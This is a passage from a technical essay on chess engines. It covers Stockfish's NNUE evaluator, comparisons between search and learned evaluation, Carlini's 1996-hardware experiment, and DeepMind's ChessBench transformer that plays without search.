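The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Braun tested each level against two opponents and used the result of the closer match. The ratings calculated from the two matches differed by 128 points at 100 simulations, but by four at 100,000. The deeper searches also ran several simulations at once to save time, which weakens play slightly. Neither problem is large enough to explain how much the gains shrink. Braun's ratings can't be compared with those from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

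Braun also trained a much smaller network of about 470,000 weights on positions from the larger network's self-play, using the search results and game results stored with them. The small network reached a rating of 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000, while the large network reached 2,925 with only 1,000. The small network therefore needed about a hundred times as many simulations to make up for its weaker judgement and play at roughly the same level.

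A smaller network is faster, but by less than its size suggests. An earlier small network had a thirteenth of its teacher's weights but could run only about three times as many simulations in the same time, because building the tree and moving data also take time. With 64 simulations each, it trailed its teacher by 291 points. With 186 simulations to the teacher's 64, it still trailed by 166. In this program, the slower, better network won at equal time, the reverse of what happened to NeuroChess.

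More search can widen the difference between two networks. Another small network of Braun's trailed its teacher by 176 points when each ran 25 simulations and by 258 points when each ran 250. Braun's explanation is that a deeper search amplifies the advantage of a better policy. A policy that gives the right moves high probabilities saves simulations at every position in the tree, and these savings add up as the tree deepens.

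## Stockfish's small fast network, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero's network was slow, and DeepMind made up for it with a different search and special chips. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a network for engines that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, that was fast enough for an ordinary processor to run inside an alpha-beta search. The design is known as NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's developers adopted it in 2020. The learned evaluator then clearly beat one of the strongest hand-written evaluators in chess, using the same search and the same time on the clock.

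### Pairing every piece with a king

NNUE's inputs are yes-or-no facts about pairs of pieces, and one piece in each pair is always a king. For example, one input is on when White's king is on e1 and White has a knight on g1. Another is on when White's king is on e1 and Black has a queen on d8. In chess there are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five types in two colours) and 64 squares for that piece:

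64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs

A second set of 40,960 inputs, for Black's king, uses the same weights with the board turned around. Each set makes up half of the first layer.

NNUE pairs each piece with the king's square because the king's position changes what the other pieces are worth. A black knight on g4 is much more dangerous to a white king on g1 than to one on c1. An evaluator with one weight for "black knight on g4" has to average over both cases, while NNUE has separate weights for each. The shogi program Bonanza had already used tables of this kind, but it only added up the entries. Nasu fed the pairs into a network, which can also respond to combinations of them.

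Each input has a column of 256 weights in the first layer. The program adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, which gives 256 totals for each king, or 512 in all. Three much smaller layers then turn the 512 numbers into 32, the 32 into another 32, and those into a single score.

The network Stockfish first adopted therefore had about 10.5 million weights in its first layer and only about 17,000 in the others. Its total is more than a third of the number in AlphaZero's network. It counts as small because it does little arithmetic. In a position with all 32 pieces on the board, only 30 of the 40,960 inputs for each king are on, and the program skips the weights for the inputs that are off.

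### The arithmetic of one move

Suppose White's king is on e1, Black's is on e8, and White moves a knight from g1 to f3. In White's half of the first layer, one input switches off (king on e1, knight on g1) and one switches on (king on e1, knight on f3). The program keeps the old totals in memory, so it can subtract one column and add another. With three totals instead of 256, the calculation might look like this:

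| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored totals | 12 | −5 | 40 |
| Subtract the column for the knight on g1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Add the column for the knight on f3 | 7 | −4 | 5 |
| New totals | 16 | −10 | 47 |

Adding up all 30 columns again would give exactly the same totals, because the weights are whole numbers and no rounding errors build up over a long line of moves. Black's half changes in the same way, using the columns for a king on e8. When the search takes the move back, it returns to the totals it had before.

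This is how many additions and subtractions the first layer needs in different cases:

| Case | Columns | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing both halves from nothing, 30 pieces besides the kings | 60 | 15,360 |
| Quiet move | 4 | 1,024 |
| Capture | 6 | 1,536 |
| King move, 30 pieces besides the kings | 30 | 7,680 |
| King move, 8 pieces besides the kings | 8 | 2,048 |

A king move takes a lot of computation because it changes every input in that king's half at once. But kings mostly stay put until the endgame, when there are fewer columns to add.

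Updating the first layer after a quiet move takes a fifteenth of the work of recomputing it, but the saving for the whole network is smaller because the later layers must be computed in full for every position scored. They need 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications. A modern processor can handle 16 of the first layer's numbers, or 32 of the smaller numbers in the later layers, in a single instruction. A quiet move therefore takes about 64 instructions for the update and 545 for the later layers, or 609 in total, compared with 1,505 if the first layer were recomputed. Updating removes about 60 percent of the arithmetic, ignoring the time it takes to fetch the weights from memory.

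The trick suits alpha-beta because that search mostly steps between positions one move apart. Hand-written evaluators had long kept running totals of material in much the same way. The trick works in a network only because the first layer is a plain sum and all the non-linear operations come after it.

### Training on the scores of a search

NeuroChess and DeepChess had relied on noisy game results for training. Stockfish's developers instead trained their network on engine evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", according to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

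Suppose the old evaluator, inside a search d plies deep, gives position p the score S. Training moves the network's own score for p, which it computes without trying any moves, towards S. If the network copied these scores perfectly, then

a D-ply search with the network = a search of D + d plies with the old evaluator

If the network scores each final position of a ten-ply search as an eight-ply search would, the search is in effect eighteen plies deep. Maharaj and colleagues therefore call the network a "search depth multiplier", although the two depths are added, not multiplied. Stockfish needs about 1.4 times as many nodes for each extra ply, so searching eight plies deeper would normally take about 15 times as many. The network instead makes each evaluation slower.

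No network copies the scores perfectly, so the real gain is smaller. For example, in the quiet position from KnightCap's search, an enemy knight can fork the king and queen on the next ply. An eight-ply search finds the fork and labels the position lost. The network can learn that knights within reach of such squares are dangerous, but it may miss that a bishop covers the square in one position and not in another. The main search catches many of these mistakes.

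The network also learns the old evaluator's faults from the labels. If the evaluator overrates a pair of bishops, and eight plies of search don't reveal the error, the network learns to overrate them too. Developers can reduce this by putting the trained network into the engine, labelling new positions with it and training again. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the networks that volunteers tried in summer 2020 were trained with a mixture of supervised learning, which fits labels like these, and reinforcement learning, where the program learns from its own play. TreeStrap had done much the same years earlier with a weighted sum.

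### August 2020: half the speed, 90 points stronger

Stockfish's developers merged NNUE on 6 August 2020 and left the hand-written evaluator in place, so that either one could score positions for the same search. They tested them against each other at equal time:

| Time per side | Processor threads | Games | Won, drawn, lost by the network | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 – 27,264 – 8,543 | 93 ± 2 |
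| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 – 24,567 – 2,677 | 89 ± 2 |

This is about as clean a measurement of the evaluation gap as anyone has made, and the learned evaluator is ahead. The games were very fast, and the developers warned that the gain depended somewhat on the hardware, so they claimed only "> 80 Elo".

The network won although it made the engine much slower. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the engine searched more than 50 million positions per second with the network, half its usual speed. By the rule of 73 Elo points per doubling, a program that slows down this much and still comes out 93 points ahead must judge positions well enough to gain roughly 165 points at equal nodes, a score of about 72 percent. An evaluator as good as NNUE but with a slowdown like NeuroChess's, or even DeepChess's, would have lost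 to Stockfish's old one or struggled to break even.

The developers kept trying to make up for the network's slower speed. On the evening of the merge, a contributor submitted a patch that used the network only when material was fairly even and the hand-written evaluator otherwise. When one side is a rook ahead, a crude score is usually good enough, and the old evaluator had a shortcut that made it especially fast in lopsided positions. A forum thread, *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*, reproduces the test, in which the patched version won 560 games, lost 400 and drew 2,208, a gain of about 18 Elo points. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, the patch made the engine up to 10 percent faster.

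Stockfish 12 was the first full release with the network and used it by default. In the release notes, the developers wrote that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.) They credited both the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole", so the result reflects more than the change of evaluator.

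Something similar happened in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes an engine that gained about 100 rating points after switching to an NNUE evaluator, winning 65 percent of its games against its previous version. Its old evaluator mostly gave each piece a value for its square, so it was easier to improve on than Stockfish's old one.

### The end of the hand-written evaluator

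For three years Stockfish included both its hand-written evaluator and a neural network. According to Stockfish's documentation, the hand-written evaluator was about 250 points weaker by the end, and the developers removed it in August 2023. They probably removed it a little earlier, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a change from 13 July that cleans up after the removal.

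*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells an old story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, programmer of the engine Shredder, that helps explain how a hand-written evaluator could fall so far behind. Shredder had made a bad positional move, and Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with it, hoping to write a fix. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that". A programmer can add a term to an evaluator only after someone has put the idea into words, whereas NNUE needs only positions and their scores to train on.

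Most of Stockfish's progress in the three years after July 2020 seems to have come from the network rather than from better search. One user in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* tried a version of Stockfish 16 with the network taken out. In blitz games it seemed about 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version from before the network, dated 31 July 2020, so three years of other changes had done little for the old evaluator. The network was 250 points ahead of that evaluator, which puts Stockfish 16 about 285 points above the July 2020 version. Only about an eighth of that gain was available without the network.

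This split is rough because it comes from one person's blitz games, and because the developers had spent those three years tuning the search to suit the network's scores. A search tuned for the old evaluator might have gained more.

Another user in the thread complained that the network was a black box that "sucks out style". The xiangqi study, by contrast, describes its own engine as playing like a robot before the change and in a dynamic, AlphaZero-like style afterwards.

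### Fifty times as many positions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr happened to measure the gap between the two evaluators in another way. In Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they were looking for contradictions in the judgements of very strong programs, and wanted versions of Stockfish about as strong as Leela Chess Zero searching 400 positions per move. They took Stockfish 15.1, which still had both evaluators, and varied the number of nodes it could search. At each setting it played at least 1,000 games against Leela, until they found the setting where the score was about even:

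| Program | Positions searched per move for equal strength |
|---|---|
| Leela | 400 |
| Stockfish with the network | about 81,000 |
| Stockfish with the hand-written evaluator | about 4,100,000 |

The hand-written evaluator needed about 50 times as many nodes as the network to reach the same strength. Even if it ran twice as fast, as in 2020, it would need about 25 times as long. (In one place the paper gives 1.4 million nodes instead of 4.1 million, which would make the ratio 17. The larger figure appears more often and is probably right.)

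At 73 Elo points per doubling, a factor of 50 (5.7 doublings) comes to about 410 points, and a factor of 17 to about 300. Adding about 73 points for the network's slowness to the documentation's 250 points at equal time gives roughly 320 at equal nodes. These estimates agree fairly well, considering that the 73-point rule comes from games with about a minute per side, while searching 81,000 nodes takes a fraction of a second.

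The consistency tests show what the extra nodes were doing. In one, Fluri and colleagues scored a position, played the engine's own best move and scored the result. If the engine is right, the two scores should match. In another, they rotated or mirrored positions without pawns, which shouldn't change the score at all. The table gives the share of positions in which the scores differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

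| Stockfish version | After its own best move | After rotating or mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 81,000 nodes | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Hand-written, 4.1 million nodes | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written, 81,000 nodes | 4.4% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the engine with the hand-written evaluator was more consistent because it searched much more. With the same number of nodes, it did about as well as the engine with the network on the first test and much worse on the second. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluator. Stockfish converts its scores into very confident predictions, which inflates the percentages in every row.

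### Ratings in 2026

On 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a long-running set of engine rankings, rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*). With a 208-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77 percent against Leela, though Leela has won tournaments against Stockfish. Leela's large network is designed for graphics cards and Stockfish's for ordinary processors, so the lead depends partly on the hardware each engine runs on.

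Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, give ratings of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and 2747 for the first version, a difference of 945 points. The 40-point gap between their figure and the one from April probably reflects a different list or date. The developers released Stockfish 19 in September 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 points over version 18 in their own tests (Stockfish, 2026).

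The network has changed a good deal since Nasu's design. Recent versions also have inputs for threats. KnightCap and Giraffe had also used information about which pieces attack which. Version 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns and drops some redundant threat inputs. Stockfish's developers still choose the network's inputs, and training sets how much each one counts. From version 16.1 until version 19, Stockfish also had a smaller second network, which the developers removed because it did badly in some positions.

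### Could a 1996 computer have run it?

If a network this small and fast can beat a hand-written evaluator, neural networks may have trailed in the 1990s because computers were too slow or because nobody had thought of the design. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) tested modern methods on a computer of the time, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 64 megabytes of memory. One experiment added newer search techniques, a better quiescence search and an NNUE evaluator to the 1996 version of Crafty. The other adapted Stockfish to the old machine. Language models wrote the code for both.

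| Program | Machine | 1 second per move | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, simple port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned for the Pentium | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |

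At one second per move, better software added 719 points to Crafty on the old machine, and a modern processor added 615 points to the old program. The 104-point difference is about the size of the combined margin of error, so the modernised Crafty on the old machine was roughly as strong as the old version on the modern processor. Over three decades, better programming improved Crafty at least about as much as faster chips did.

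Carlini attributes 720 of 1,335 points of progress to software. The 1,335 matches the sum of the two gains in the table, each measured from the same starting point. Adding the gains assumes that better software helps as much on a fast machine as on a slow one, which is doubtful when each increase in search depth helps less than the one before.

Carlini also ran 100 games between a modern engine on the Pentium Pro and the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. The modern engine won 78, drew 17 and lost 5, a lead of about 320 Elo points.

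The old hardware did weaken Stockfish. At one second per move, the simple port was weaker than the modernised Crafty, and tuning it for the Pentium added 350 points. At ten seconds, tuning added only 169. Slow arithmetic was probably part of the problem. The Pentium Pro has no instructions that carry out many small multiplications at once, so it would need at least 87 microseconds for the 17,440 multiplications in the later layers of Stockfish's 2020 network. That allows at most about 11,500 evaluations per second, far fewer than Belle's special hardware performed in 1980.

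The article's rating of 3300 for the tuned Stockfish at classical time controls is an extrapolation, because one old computer can't play enough long games to measure it. The longest time control measured was 30 seconds per move, which gave a rating of 3180. Carlini estimated that a classical game allows about six minutes per move, including the opponent's thinking time. That is 12 times as long, or about 2.3 triplings. At 70 points per tripling, the rating would be about 3340, which Carlini lowered to 3300 to allow for diminishing returns.

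The allowance may be too small. Going from one second to ten gained 263 points, or about 125 per tripling, but going from ten seconds to thirty gained only 71. If the gain kept falling by about that proportion with each tripling, the rating would end up nearer 3250. Either number is far above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800, although he earned his against people, not engines.

The 719-point gain for Crafty comes from the search methods and the network together, so the experiment doesn't show that the network was what a 1996 engine lacked. An earlier test suggests that search and a good hand-written evaluator could have supplied much of the gain. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the rating of Stockfish 8, which had no network, fell from 3400 to about 3000 when its computing power was cut to that of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. By the same estimate, Stockfish 8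 running on a 100 MHz 486, a processor available in 1994, would have matched Kasparov.

These ratings come from a different scale and a slightly faster processor than Carlini's, so subtracting one from the other would be a misleading measure of the network's contribution. They still make it likely that a hand-written evaluator with modern search would have beaten every engine of 1996 on the same desktop computer. The 2020 tests are better evidence of what the network adds because only the evaluator changed. In those tests the network added about 90 points, on processors much better suited to it than the Pentium Pro.

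The networks also had to be trained, and those on Carlini's Pentium were trained with modern data on modern computers. In 1996, labelling the positions alone would have been slow, though perhaps not impossible. At one second per position, a single Pentium Pro would have needed 116 days to label ten million positions, and 30 of them would have needed about four days. But the labels would have come from an engine like the 1996 Crafty, rated about 2000 at that speed, and ten million positions is few for a network with 10.5 million weights. A smaller network might have needed less data, but it is unclear whether one trained that way would have beaten the hand-written evaluators of the time.

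## ChessBench, 2024: a large network taught by Stockfish to play without search

Stockfish's developers trained a network on the results of searches and then ran it inside another search. If a network trained on the same kind of label learns well enough what a search would conclude, a program can play the network's highest-scored move without searching. The difference in strength between that program and the engine that labelled its data is the simplest form of the search gap.

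### Three million positions in 2018

Sabatelli, Bidoia and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Learning to Evaluate Chess Positions with Deep Neural Networks and Limited Lookahead* (2018). They took about three million positions from strong players' games on an internet server, had Stockfish score each one with a search, and trained networks to reproduce the scores. Their best network had three layers of 2,048 hidden units and learned from the raw board. To choose a move, it scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score.

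They reported a typical error of about 0.04 in Stockfish's units. But they had rescaled all the scores to lie between 0 and 1 before training, so the error was about 4 percent of the whole range, not 0.04 of a pawn. If the scores ran from −10 to +10 pawns, that would be 0.8 of a pawn.

The network played unevenly. On the Kaufman Test, a set of 25 difficult positions, it found the best move only twice. In 17 positions, its move worsened its position by no more than 1.5 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, so it usually kept a playable position. In six others, its move worsened its position by 4.2 to 5.9 pawns or, in one case, allowed a forced mate. Those six positions depended on deep tactical combinations.

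The same thing happened in 30 games on the server chess24, where the network performed at a rating of about 2000, with a margin of error of about 130 points because there were so few games. It won every game against opponents rated below 2000 but got only two draws against titled masters, who usually beat it in the middlegame. It played best in endgames, where tactics are rarer. Sabatelli and colleagues proposed adding a quiescence search.

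These failures seem to come from a lack of tactical depth. But the network was small and trained on only three million examples, so a larger one with more data might learn the tactics too.

### Fifteen billion move values

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that possibility with about 5,000 times as many labels. Their dataset, ChessBench, starts from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023, which contain about 530 million distinct positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

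The human games supply only the positions. The labels don't depend on who won or which moves the players chose, so they avoid the noise in DeepChess's data. They also cover moves that no sensible player would make, which were missing from NeuroChess's grandmaster games.

Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawn scores into winning chances with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

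A lead of one pawn becomes a win percentage of 59.1, and a lead of nine pawns becomes 96.5. The range from 0 to 100 is divided into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide. The network predicts the probability that a move's value falls in each bin, and the move's score is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which every part of the input can use information from every other part at each layer. Its input is the position, written as 77 characters, and one symbol for a move. Ruoss and colleagues trained versions with 9, 136 and 270 million weights (9M, 136M and 270M). At each turn the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

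Memorization can't explain much of the result. About 15 percent of the positions in a separate test set also occur in the training data, but these are mostly openings. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions occur there.

### How close the networks came to Stockfish

The networks and Stockfish took part in the same tournament and puzzle test as AlphaZero, with 400 games for each pair of programs:

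| Program | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | No | 2025 ± 18 | 88.9% |
| 136M network | No | 2259 ± 16 | 94.5% |
| 270M network | No | 2299 ± 15 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 ± 18 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 ± 23 | 100.0% |

The training labels came from Stockfish set to spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The largest network finished 412 Elo points behind that version of Stockfish, which means it would score about 9 points in 100 games against it. Still, the network solved 19 of every 20 puzzles without ever looking at a reply. It also finished well above AlphaZero's networks playing without search, though 171 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

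Stockfish evaluated the ChessBench positions by spending 50 milliseconds on every legal move, so a hopeless move got as much time as a good one. The total was about 1.5 seconds for an average position. Stockfish played 224 Elo points stronger when it could divide that time as it normally does. The network therefore learned from a weaker version of Stockfish, and it is rated 636 points below Stockfish dividing the same total time normally.

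Puzzle accuracy overstates how close the network is to the engines. AlphaZero with search solved practically the same share of the puzzles as the 270M network but had a much higher rating. One reason is that a puzzle begins where the side to move has a winning tactic. In a game, a player must also avoid every move that gives the opponent one, dozens of times in a row. A program that blundered on one move in a hundred would blunder at least once in about a third of its 40-move games.

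Larger networks did better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 points, and doubling that size added another 40.

### Repetition and won positions

The network receives only the current position, so no amount of training could teach it to detect a draw by repetition, which occurs when the same position arises three times in a game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program check whether a move would make a position occur for the third time and, if so, set the move's value to 50 percent. The program still couldn't detect that an opponent was steering towards a repetition a few moves later.

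The labels caused a second problem. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues gave all such positions a value of 100 percent. Their formula also puts any lead of more than about 13 pawns in the top bin. In one game the 9M network could have forced mate in three moves but played a check that led to mate in five, because the two moves had the same label. A program with no record of its last move can switch between winning plans every turn without finishing the game.

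So when the network scored its five best moves above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred.

Goldberg (2024) objected in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search* that using Stockfish this way meant the program did search after all. Without that help, it might shuffle two rooks around a lone king forever, which no grandmaster would do. The objection is fair, but the effect on strength was probably modest. Stockfish stepped in only when the game was already as good as won, so it could not find good moves in difficult positions or undo blunders.

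Goldberg's more important point was that the network had learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, although many readers took its success to mean that a network could learn chess by watching games. Stockfish produced each of the 15.3 billion training labels with a 50-millisecond search, which covers perhaps 250,000 positions on a four-core processor. The program needs no search during play because it learned from these results, and Ruoss and colleagues themselves describe their work as distilling Stockfish's search into a network.

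### 2895 against people, 2299 against programs

On Lichess, the 270M network earned a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, but only 2299 in 228 games played nearly all against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the difference.

One explanation for the network's lower rating against programs is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes get a draw when the network fails to win. This can't account for much of the gap. A player rated 2895 should score about 97 percent against opponents rated 2299. For these draws alone to lower that to 50 percent, the network would have to draw nearly every game it should have won, even though it had Stockfish's help in those positions.

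Another is that people and programs on Lichess form two separate pools, since most people there rarely play bots. The evidence for this is good. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, rated only 2940 against the bots. According to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the peak Lichess rating of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was 500 points above his peak international rating. That puts it above 3300. Stockfish is far stronger than Carlsen, so ratings in the bot pool must run hundreds of points lower for the same strength. (Stockfish's figure comes from only 42 games, so the size of the shift is rough.)

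The third reason is that the network makes an occasional tactical mistake, which programs punish and people often miss. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master level and above to study its games, and they found that most losses to bots came from "just one tactical blunder". In one game, the network, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the line from White's queen to the bishop. White captured the bishop on the next move, a loss that a four-ply search would have detected.

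The masters also described an aggressive style that suits play against humans. The network often sacrificed material to expose the enemy king. At least one sacrifice was unsound, but the opponent made a mistake six moves later. In another game, the network strongly preferred a capture that Stockfish rejected, but its scores agreed with Stockfish's on the next move.

The Lichess games can't show how much of the 600-point gap comes from the player pools and how much from blunders, because the opponents differed. In the tournament, all the programs played each other, and the network still trailed its teacher by 412 points. Its tactical weakness is therefore real, even if the pools inflate the 600-point gap.

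### Whether 2895 means grandmaster strength

Ruoss and colleagues described the rating against people as grandmaster level, but the LessWrong post disputed this. The grandmaster title requires an international rating of 2500, and the post's guess was that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than international ones, perhaps more at the top. The post also noted that Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically, so the people who look the bot up and challenge it may not be typical players.

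One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against people of all levels. The post's author accepted this and added a correction to the top of the post. Another commenter said most grandmasters are rated between 2600 and 2800 in Lichess blitz, which would make 2895 a strong grandmaster's rating.

If two players are equal and never draw, a given player wins 6–0 in one match out of 64 on average, so the result is decent evidence, though only about that one opponent. The two losses in 365 games are harder to interpret without the opponents' ratings. The claim seems right for blitz but probably doesn't extend to slow games, because a grandmaster plays much better with two hours than with three minutes, while the network would choose the same moves either way.

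Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reported that the project's newest networks solved more hard puzzles than the 270M network, also without search. A commenter had therefore been wrong to say that the 270M network was surely the furthest anyone had got without search.

### New ratings in 2026

In October 2026 the three ChessBench networks got a second set of ratings in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess network that follows written descriptions of a playing style. Badanin needed strong opponents for comparison. Each ChessBench network played 1,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, weakened to a nominal rating of 2000. The networks played their highest-scoring legal move, apparently without any help in won positions.

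Each also played Badanin's own networks. Badanin then calculated a second rating from all the games together, using a model that finds the set of strengths that best fits every result:

| Network | 2024 tournament | 2026, against weakened Stockfish | 2026, fitted to all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 2025 | 2403 | 2321 |
| 136M | 2259 | 2584 | 2431 |
| 270M | 2299 | 2505 | 2418 |

The columns use different scales, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The most surprising change is that the 136M network overtook the 270M one, by 79 rating points. But at these ratings a network scores about 95 percent or more, so small differences in score become large differences in rating. The lead corresponds to about 18 game points in 1,000 games. In the fitted ratings it shrinks to 13 rating points, well within the margin of error.

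The two large networks are therefore probably about equally strong. The gain from 9 to 270 million weights also looks smaller, about 100 points instead of 274, although testing against a weakened Stockfish may understate the gain. That version mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, so a small network can win by waiting for the mistakes.

Badanin's results also allow a rough comparison between training on engine labels and training on human moves. Badanin's base network has 210 million weights and learned to predict the moves in 1.07 billion games between good players. The 9M network, which learned from Stockfish's labels on a hundredth as many games, scored 85 percent against it, a lead of about 300 rating points. Some of that lead may come from running the 9M network on every legal move, which Badanin's does not do. Networks trained on human moves don't always trail by so much. Maia-3,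 a 79-million-weight network that also predicts human moves, has a fitted rating of 2271, only 50 points below the 9M network.

### Labels, sampling and depth

Ruoss and colleagues ran a series of ablations, experiments that change one part of the training and leave the rest alone. They used a network of about 9 million weights, one million games and 1,000 puzzles:

| What they varied | Setting | Puzzles solved |
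|---|---|---|
| Training target | Value of every legal move | 83.3% |
| | Value of the position | 77.5% |
| | Best move only | 65.7% |
| Sampling of positions | Every distinct position equally often | 83.3% |
| | As often as it occurs in real games | 49.9% |
| Layers, with the same number of weights | 2 | 54.7% |
| | 4 | 40.5% |
| | 8 | 79.5% |
| | 16 | 81.3% |
| | 32 | 79.5% |
| Stockfish's time per label | 0.05 s | 84.0% |
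| | 0.1 s | 85.4% |
| | 0.2 s | 84.3% |
| | 0.5 s | 83.3% |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, because what seems to be the same default setup scored from 82.0 to 84.0 percent in different parts of the study.

The advantage of move values over position values is confounded by the amount of data. One million games give 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million position values, because each position has about 30 legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues checked this by training all three kinds of network on 40 million examples each and playing them against each other. The ratings are relative to the network that copied the best move:

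| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, networks trained on the two kinds of value played equally well. The network trained to copy the best move stayed about 250 points behind, so the amount of data doesn't explain its weakness. Label quality doesn't explain it either, because Stockfish had to score every legal move to find the best one, which took about 30 times as much computing as scoring a position.

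Ruoss and colleagues think the copying network did worse because its training labels contain less information. A label that names only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost a queen. They suspect that training on the scores of all the moves would close most of the gap. The copying network also runs only once per turn, while the others run about 30 times. This difference may have contributed to the similar gap between AlphaZero's policy network and its stronger value network.

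Most strikingly, accuracy on puzzles fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent when the network was trained on positions at their natural frequency, although the labels were equally good. The starting position occurs in every game and popular openings in many thousands, so much of the training was spent on the same few positions.

The amount of data partly explains this difference too, since the network with natural sampling was trained on fewer distinct positions in the same number of steps. But the comparison shows that accurate labels aren't enough when the positions are badly chosen. The early programs that learned from game records had both inaccurate labels and a narrow range of positions.

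Giving Stockfish ten times as long for each label made no measurable difference to the network. The longer searches must have been more accurate, so a network of this size was failing to learn everything in the labels from the quicker ones. More data and a larger network did help, but adding weights helps only if there is enough data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, and with 100,000 games they no longer did.

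The depth test bears on whether a network can do something like a search internally. A search proceeds step by step, and each layer of a transformer could in principle carry out one step, so a deeper network might look further ahead. Going from 8 layers to 16 and then 32 changed the result by less than two points either way, which is within the noise. The drop at four layers has no obvious explanation and suggests that some runs trained badly. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that depth matters up to about 16 layers. At a fixed number of weights, though, a deeper network is also narrower, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding layers.

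The ChessBench researchers also tried a convolutional network, the type AlphaZero used, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. It solved only 17.3 percent of the puzzles, but they hadn't tuned it and expected a specialised version to do much better. Sabatelli and colleagues had also found convolutional networks weaker. AlphaZero's success suggests that the problem in both cases was the setup.

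### Tests on unfamiliar positions

In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back rank are arranged at random before the game, so opening knowledge is almost useless. A traditional engine loses little because its search works from any position. The 9M network had a rating of 2054 against bots in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random. Ruoss and colleagues took the 515-point drop as a sign that the positions differed too much from those in training. But the two ratings come from different pools, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

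Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied the question more carefully. They trained a 270M network of their own on the ChessBench positions, using only the best move as the label. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on others it could not have seen. They also let it choose illegal moves, so they could check whether it had learned the rules:

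| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra or same-coloured pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

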